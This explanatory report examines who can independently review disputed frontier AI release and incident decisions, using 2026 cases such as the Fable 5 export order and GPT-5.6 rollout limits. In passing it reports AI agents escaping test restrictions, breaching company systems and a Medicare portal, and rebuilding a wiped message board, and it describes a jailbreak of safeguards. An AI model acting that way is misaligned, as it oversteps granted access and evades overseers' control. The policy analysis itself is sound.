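# Independent second review of disputed frontier AI release and incident decisions

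## What a second review of a release or incident decision is

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The companies that build them usually decide whether to release a model to the public, on what terms, and how to respond when it causes trouble. Sometimes a government decides instead. If a company withdraws a model on disputed evidence, and the company, its customers and outside researchers disagree about whether that was right, who can review the decision a second time?

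Suppose a company has been selling access to a model for six weeks when a security firm reports that the model broke into a replica of a water utility's control system in 6 of 20 attempts. The company's own testers try it 40 times. The model succeeds once, and that time it also escapes the replica and reaches the utility's real network. The company withdraws the model the next morning and tells the utility four days later. A hospital group that had built its scheduling around the model wants it back. Some outside researchers think the security firm gave the model too many hints, while others think the company should never have released it. The company stands by everything it did.

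As of December 2026, these people appear to have no standing body to take the matter to. Courts and regulators offer some legal routes, but Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a real case that raises the question.

### Who makes the first decision

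A release decision is a decision to release, restrict, delay, withhold or withdraw a model. A developer can release a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it. It can also keep the weights private and let people use the model only through an interface it controls (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). The difference matters for any later review because the developer can close its interface but can't recall weights that other people have copied.

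An incident decision is a decision on how to respond to an incident: whom to notify and when, what to stop, and when to resume. The four days' silence in the invented case is one example. Incident decisions are easy to overlook, as a real incident at OpenAI shows. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a brief on it by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.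 The engineers' response to the May traffic and the restarting of the tests were both incident decisions, whether or not anyone thought of them that way at the time.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to classify as minor. A reviewer who looks only at the final announcement might miss the earlier decision that determined the outcome.

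The first decision is whichever of these someone disputes, and senior management often makes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's rules, under which the testing team reports any model that exceeds a critical capability threshold to the senior vice-president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews the evidence for them as part of a "go/no-go decision". The paper gave Amazon a score of 10 percent for having designated people to advise and challenge management on risk, because the rules list several reviewers but nobody whose job is clearly to object.

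Rules like Amazon's are safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes the safeguards it will require at given levels of capability. Developers usually apply their frameworks to themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own framework and so needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the additional evaluations and judged the result.

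OpenAI also gives a board committee a role in these decisions. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company selling OpenAI's products. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

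The heise online article *OpenAI founds independent body* listed the committee's four members in 2024: Zico Kolter, the chair and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, a technology founder and investor; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had worked at Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a former US Army general. All four sat on OpenAI's board, and heise online found it unclear how the committee could be independent. It contrasted the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content decisions, has no members who hold other positions at Meta, and issues rulings that Meta must follow.

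The October 2025 restructuring separated the committee slightly more from the business. Kolter, the chair, sits on the nonprofit's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. However, Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members were still OpenAI directors. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and is also an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since joined the committee. The OpenAI Foundation gives him a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board too.

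For an appeal, though, the committee's role matters more than its members' distance from the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as a "critical decision maker". If it approved a release or let one go ahead, anyone complaining to it about that release would be complaining to one of the parties responsible.

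A government agency can also make the first decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually authorise the deployment of high-risk models based on independent tests, and could require more tests or safeguards if the results fell short. An agency with that power would need someone to check its decisions, just as a company does, because it might approve a dangerous model or keep a useful one off the market for no good reason.

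### Four things that are not a second review

In a second review, a body independent of the original decision-maker examines the decision afresh and has the power to uphold it, change it, send it back or advise on it. People often use "review" more loosely, for work that would do nothing to settle the dispute over the withdrawn model.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do. In the invented case, an evaluator would measure how often the model breaks into the replica, with which tools and after how many hints. That could explain why the security firm got 30 percent and the company 2.5 percent, but it would not settle whether to withdraw the model. A 2.5 percent success rate might be intolerable without safeguards and acceptable with good ones, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,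 2026) follows the established standards in separating risk analysis from deployment decisions. Analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and deployment decisions come later, when the risk is compared with criteria set in advance.

An audit has a wider scope than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It recommends that auditors look at the whole organisation, because tests of a model in isolation can't show, for example, whether the company's monitoring works. An auditor of the invented company would ask whether it ran the tests that its safety framework promises and whether its replica was properly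 sealed off. The answers bear on whether the company was right to withdraw the model but don't decide it, because a company's decision can be right or wrong however good its procedures are.

Brundage and colleagues want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh audit work, which brings an audit close in time to a dispute, but the audit still produces only findings. The outside assessments that OpenAI began in November 2026 are an example. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) get access to some of the material that OpenAI's own researchers use. Apollo's team of six will spend four months testing claims such as that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and will then publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information,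 but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Fuller access would give the assessors better evidence but would not by itself let them reverse a release.

An incident investigation establishes what happened and why. In the invented case, investigators would trace how the model got from the replica into the utility's network, who noticed, and when. The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident is work of this type. Its main conclusion was a general one, that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. A second review would start from such findings and judge whether waiting four days was defensible given what the company knew on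 each of those days. The public reviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose after serious failures would likewise judge the decision and not the outcome. A reasonable decision can turn out badly, and an investigation that opens only after harm would never examine a reckless decision that happened to turn out fine.

The remaining option is for the company to reconsider its own decision. It already holds the evidence and can act the same day. Self-examination can also find problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. But the managers of the invented company would be judging their own decision, with the hospital group's contract and the company's reputation at stake. An internal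 appeals unit would help somewhat. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that private actors have one, structurally separate from the people who made the decision, and that complaints can then go to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator.

### Correcting an error and guiding later decisions

Appeals correct errors in the case at hand and give developers guidance for later cases. If the security firm's test was worthless, the hospital group should get its model back. To guide all developers in later cases, a panel might rule that a company may withdraw a model on a single unreplicated test as long as it repeats the test within two weeks.

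*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that anyone affected by an AI-backed decision be able to get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, with an explanation and a remedy, and that reviewers have the information they need for a "meaningful second look". It also recommends a public register of appeals, outcomes and resulting rule changes, so that individual complaints improve the rules for everyone. The paper is about decisions that organisations make about people with the help of AI, so applying it to decisions about the models themselves is an inference. The two purposes, reconsidering the decision and improving the rules, carry over easily, but a panel seldom has time for both.

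A filter is the test that a request must pass before the panel hears the case in full. People who design filters usually give more weight to settling unclear rules than to correcting mistakes, mostly because the panel's time is scarce. Somebody has already decided the case once, and hearing it again to fix a mistake of fact helps the people involved, whereas settling an unclear rule helps everyone who will have to apply it.

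That argument depends on an uncorrected mistake doing fairly little harm, or at least harming only people who had a chance to argue their side. This is often true of a contract dispute between two firms. The dispute over the withdrawn model is public, in the sense that its outcome falls largely on people who are not parties to it, such as everyone who drinks the utility's water. If the company puts the model back on sale by mistake, the case may be the one most worth hearing even if it raises no new question of principle.

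### From a request to a ruling

A filter can admit cases on several grounds, and two matter most here. The importance ground admits a case because the answer matters beyond that case. The departure ground admits a case because the first decision conflicts, without adequate reasons, with a precedent, meaning an earlier reasoned decision or a published rule or commitment. If the invented company had kept an earlier model on sale after a similar test result and had published its reasons, the hospital group would have a precedent. A departure is very hard to show if the company never explains its decisions.

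The panel must first decide who has standing, the right to ask for a second review. The hospital group has an obvious claim because it is a customer. The utility never bought the model, and the researchers lost nothing when their argument was rejected, but the researchers may be the only people who can show that the test was flawed.

The panel may order an interim measure, which holds or changes the situation until the panel rules. The measure could keep the model off the market, or restore it for the hospital group alone under close monitoring. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, an interim measure may be the only order that has any effect, because a ruling after publication would come too late.

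The standard of review is how far the panel defers to the first decision. The panel may make a fresh judgement, asking whether it would have withdrawn the model, or defer more, down to correcting only plain error. This choice matters a lot in this field because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, there is little stable scientific consensus on the risks. When competent experts disagree about a test, almost any decision will have some respectable support, so a panel that looks only for plain error would uphold nearly everything.

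### An appeals process in the literature

Buhl and colleagues raised the idea in a 2024 paper about safety cases. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Someone else checks the case, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator relies on it. Sometimes the regulator both checks the case and decides. Buhl and colleagues expected this checking to involve more subjective judgement for frontier AI than in other industries. They also noted that outsiders would struggle to scrutinise it, because safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret. They concluded that regulators will need to consider checks and balances, "such as an appeals process or regular auditing of the review body". They did not work out who would hear an appeal or what that body could order.

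Most of the work since then has been on checks before or alongside a decision. An agreement with a state attorney general now sets out the powers of OpenAI's board committee. Brundage and colleagues have set out four levels of assurance for audits and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation but would not rule on releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal is closer to a second review. Laboratories would first publish who has the power to stop a system and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. A contract would later give an outsider the power to stop the system, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. For now they ask only for the publication, which a single laboratory could begin without waiting for the others.

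## Contested decisions of 2026 and how they were settled

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for fixing software security flaws before attackers exploit them. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Both models became available again on 1 July, after the company and the government had settled the matter between themselves.

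Three other disputes from 2026 involve OpenAI. The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI also told Australia late that one of its agents had got into a Medicare portal, and it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The order to suspend Fable and Mythos

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told officials the launch date several times and they had not objected. Anthropic itself goes further in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying the government explicitly approved the release.

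The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable and found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models worried him. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

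Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Herrera and Nolan's source close to the company also said that the ultimatum came without warning. All of these sources are anonymous. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That report gives the official's version some support.

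The 90-minute deadline would have expired at about 2:30 p.m. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The deadline was therefore a demand made by telephone, more than four hours before Anthropic had anything in writing to contest.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence from his own department before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance and explained how to apply for a licence,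 as Bloomberg reported in an article that News Times ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about whether it contained reasons. Bloomberg's reporters found no basis in it for the restrictions. Reuters' reporters wrote in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by iTnews, that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. Lutnick probably named a type of risk without giving evidence for it, which would fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally.

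The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis at the time, as Just Security pointed out. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. The essay calls it odd that Commerce relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress and the agencies never designed these powers for AI systems that the public can use over the internet.

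The order did not go through interagency review either, and the law did not require one, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls.

### How much the bypass mattered

Anthropic and the administration both accept that Amazon's researchers bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how much that matters.

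Anthropic based its argument on a comparison with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) cites a company source who said that developers had already patched the vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

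Many in the security industry agreed. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported more than 100, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

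The administration considered the capability of the model behind the safeguard. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 matters less, even if it produces the same result, because it gives an attacker access to a less capable model. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first refused to do anything because it did not regard the problem as real. Another source said the government would never have acted if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

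Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the findings in the Amazon report would have been of little use to an attacker, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It's weaker evidence about what the next jailbreak might give access to, which matters a lot if the underlying model, Mythos 5, is as capable as Anthropic says. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company's best evidence that its safeguards are strong is the testing before launch. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic said somebody probably would find one eventually.

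The remaining question is how much risk to accept, and the government had published no threshold for a recall. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. This is a strong objection to a general rule, but the administration could reply that it meant to apply the rule only to models at Mythos's level.

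Officials may also have been worried about who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get access, but the company later added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Anthropic's side says it promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked. Lutnick's language about diversion to foreign military intelligence fits this worry better than a jailbreak of Fable. If the Amazon report was only the final trigger, Anthropic spent much of June rebutting evidence that was not the government's main concern.

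### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build.

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He attached a list of more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to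 change the list "at any time" and that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Thomas and colleagues report that, in his letter, he listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

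Lutnick kept the right to reconsider, and to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also report significant jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases.

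Only the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, reviewed the decision. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". The reported finding on the old safeguards is awkward for the government because they were in place on 12 June.

The settlement avoided that difficulty. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. He could therefore lift the order without conceding that it had been a mistake, while Anthropic continued to call the jailbreak minor. Other developers can learn from the public record what Anthropic promised, but not how serious a bypass must be before the government orders a recall.

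Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Developers would score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the two sides argued about severity without one. It is still a draft, written by companies that sell models, and the government has not said it would follow the scores.

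### What customers lost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access overnight, three days after the release, and had no part in the talks that restored it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that its suspension cut into the time they had before attackers caught up.

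The effects were wider abroad, where governments and companies had counted on access. Al Carns, a former UK armed forces minister, said British researchers, companies and hospitals had all been studying or trying out the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, thought nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. Stamos said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-US suppliers of open-weight models. A later recall, even a justified one, can't reach companies that switch.

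The product that returned to customers in July has a new classifier that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so programmers bear part of the burden of the settlement. If the technique is harmless, as Anthropic says, the extra blocking has little benefit.

### The limited rollout of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The offices wanted the limits in place while the administration built the testing framework that an executive order had called for earlier that month.

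OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

The published evidence came from OpenAI, which said that Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. OpenAI also assessed the model as below the "Critical" level in its safety framework. The government published no findings of its own, so outsiders could not tell whether officials disagreed with OpenAI's assessment or just wanted more time to test.

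OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It also called the limits a short-term step towards a wider release. Thomas and colleagues report that other critics complained that the government's choice of "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque.

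It is unclear who made the first decision. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the limits as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic, and said it had "shared" the participants' names with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list and got feedback, and that they could not share how the White House made its choices.

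The memo is probably the better guide. The request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, and someone familiar with that episode had already predicted to Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". The ambiguity would make appeals difficult. If a hospital software firm were refused access, OpenAI could say the government had not approved the firm, and the government could say OpenAI had limited its launch voluntarily.

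At launch, OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some abroad, and to release the model broadly within weeks. It said officials supported the plan as long as further testing raised no concerns. The officials who had asked for the limits would therefore also decide when the concerns were resolved, and neither side announced a deadline for that decision.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

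In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified Australia on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

At least ten weeks passed between the access and the notice. OpenAI didn't know what had happened until August, so the question for the period before then is whether its monitoring should have caught the agent sooner. Once it knew, each further day without notice was an incident decision. This second period lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI made the discovery.

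A company may need some of that time to confirm what its agent did, since an early notice can be wrong. But the affected government can't start urgent work, such as checking its logs and closing the gap, until somebody tells it. A reviewer would need to ask whether OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning first.

The hearing came 26 days after the notice. Members of parliament can question a company about a delay and press for a stricter rule, but by October it was too late to undo the weeks of delay for Australia. A second review could have changed the outcome only if someone outside OpenAI had known about the incident in August. The dispute was about the Australian government not knowing about it then.

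### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September it shelved the release because the model had not, in internal tests, reliably stayed within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The decision appears cautious, and holding back a model after finding such a problem is what safety frameworks call for. But nobody outside OpenAI could contest the reasons. Customers waiting for the model could not check whether the failures were serious or whether tighter limits on its tools would have been enough, and researchers who thought the problem went deeper could not check whether it also affected models that OpenAI was still selling. The four outside organisations that now assess OpenAI's claims began their work in November, too late for this decision.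 The Safety and Security Committee could not provide an independent review because it takes part in these decisions.

Delay does less damage to a review here than in the Australian case. OpenAI still has the model and can release it later, so a panel could have spent a month on the test results and its ruling would still have mattered.

### The four cases compared

The deadlines in the table are deadlines for someone to look at the decision again.

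| Decision | Written reasons | Independent reviewer | Deadline | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A letter naming a general risk, without the evidence | None; Commerce reconsidered its own order | None; the order ran "until further notice" | Controls withdrawn on conditions, with no finding on the original order |
| Limited rollout of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's blog post; no public finding from the government | None; the officials who asked for the limits kept control | None; OpenAI hoped for a broad release within weeks | A plan for wider access, without the approval criteria |
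| Timing of OpenAI's notice to Australia | Unclear | None before the notice; a parliamentary hearing afterwards | None known | A hearing, which does not produce a ruling |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results, known from press reports | None | None | The decision itself |

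## Ways to challenge a decision today, and those proposed

Anthropic could formally contest the June order on Fable and Mythos only by appealing to the Commerce Department or suing. Customers could try either as well, and one sued. But an appeal would have gone to a subordinate of the official who signed the order, and Congress has removed most of the grounds on which a court could have overturned it.

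### An appeal inside the Commerce Department

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's administrative actions ask the Under Secretary who runs it to reconsider. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice. The Under Secretary can grant or refuse an informal hearing, must decide "within a reasonable time", and must give written reasons. The original action stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it, and the Under Secretary's decision on the appeal is final.

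The rules exclude some actions from appeal, such as decisions on requests to leave the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign parties that generally can't receive US exports. They don't exclude "is informed" letters, the type Commerce sent Anthropic, so the June order was probably open to appeal until 27 July.

Commerce could have raised two objections to an appeal, though neither looks strong. Lutnick relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department's lawyers could therefore have argued that his letter was a regulation, which nobody can appeal under this procedure, but a letter to one company is not much like a regulation. They could also have argued that the bureau had taken no action, because Lutnick signed the letter himself as Commerce Secretary.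 However, the other provision he cited gives its power to the bureau.

Getting a different answer would have been much harder. Commerce would have been reconsidering its own decision, as a company does in an internal review, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. In July, before the appeal deadline, he defended the letter to a House committee, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global reported. He also said that a different part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models. An appeal about how much the jailbreak mattered would therefore have gone to an official whose bureau does not do that technical work.

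The test for who may appeal is fairly generous, and the hospital group in the invented case would have a good claim to be directly and adversely affected by an order like this one. But "is informed" letters are confidential, and the 45 days to appeal run from the date on a notice that only the recipient gets. Anthropic's customers learned of the order because the company announced it.

### What a court could have done

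People who sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court can set aside a decision if it is arbitrary or the agency didn't follow the required procedure. But Section 4821 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export controls, with two exceptions, from that Act's rules on making regulations and holding hearings and from its provisions on judicial review.

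The main remaining grounds for a challenge are the Constitution and a claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers that Congress gave it. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to win an *ultra vires* claim. Commerce had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List over forced labour, which the company denied. The company argued that the statute allowed listings for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism but not for human rights abuses. The court held that the company was unlikely to succeed, and repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". A plaintiff must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough, and the government gets extra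 deference on national security.

The best arguments against the June order would probably fail this test even if they are right, because the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the underlying technology, so Anthropic had not "released" anything to foreigners within the meaning of Commerce's regulations. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau said in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A panel that admitted cases on the departure ground would want to hear this one, because Commerce seems to have abandoned its own published position without explaining why.

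Mayer Brown also cites a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Congress would hardly need to grant that power if the bureau already had it. The spinning mill's lawyers made much the same argument from a different bill, and the court answered that an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command.

Opinions differ on whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. The standard of review matters more than that disagreement, because the government can win under the *ultra vires* test with a fairly weak reading of the statute. *Contrary to National Security*, an article on the Entity List, makes the same point about FedEx, which lost an *ultra vires* claim against the bureau but might have done better under the ordinary test.

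No judge ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". It is still unclear whether a customer can bring such a case, and an order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a court can decide.

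Courts can act faster than this when they have grounds to. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred government agencies and contractors from doing business with it, but a court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

Congress can also write a right to challenge decisions into a security law. Lawfare compares two statutes on supply-chain risks. Under the first, an interagency council handles the case, and the company gets 30 days' notice, a chance to respond, and judicial review in the D.C. Circuit. Under the second, the Pentagon acts alone, gives no notice, and can prevent judicial review by limiting disclosure of its decision. The Pentagon appears to have used the second statute against Anthropic.

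### The voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. Agencies test the model's cyber capabilities against classified benchmarks, and the National Security Agency makes the final decision on whether it is a "covered frontier model".

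The order leaves that term undefined (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to define it and write the rest of the framework. That week, De Mooy wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. A developer may therefore learn that its model is covered but not why. Neither the law firm nor the research service describes any way to contest that finding. Executive orders also usually state that they create no rights enforceable in court.

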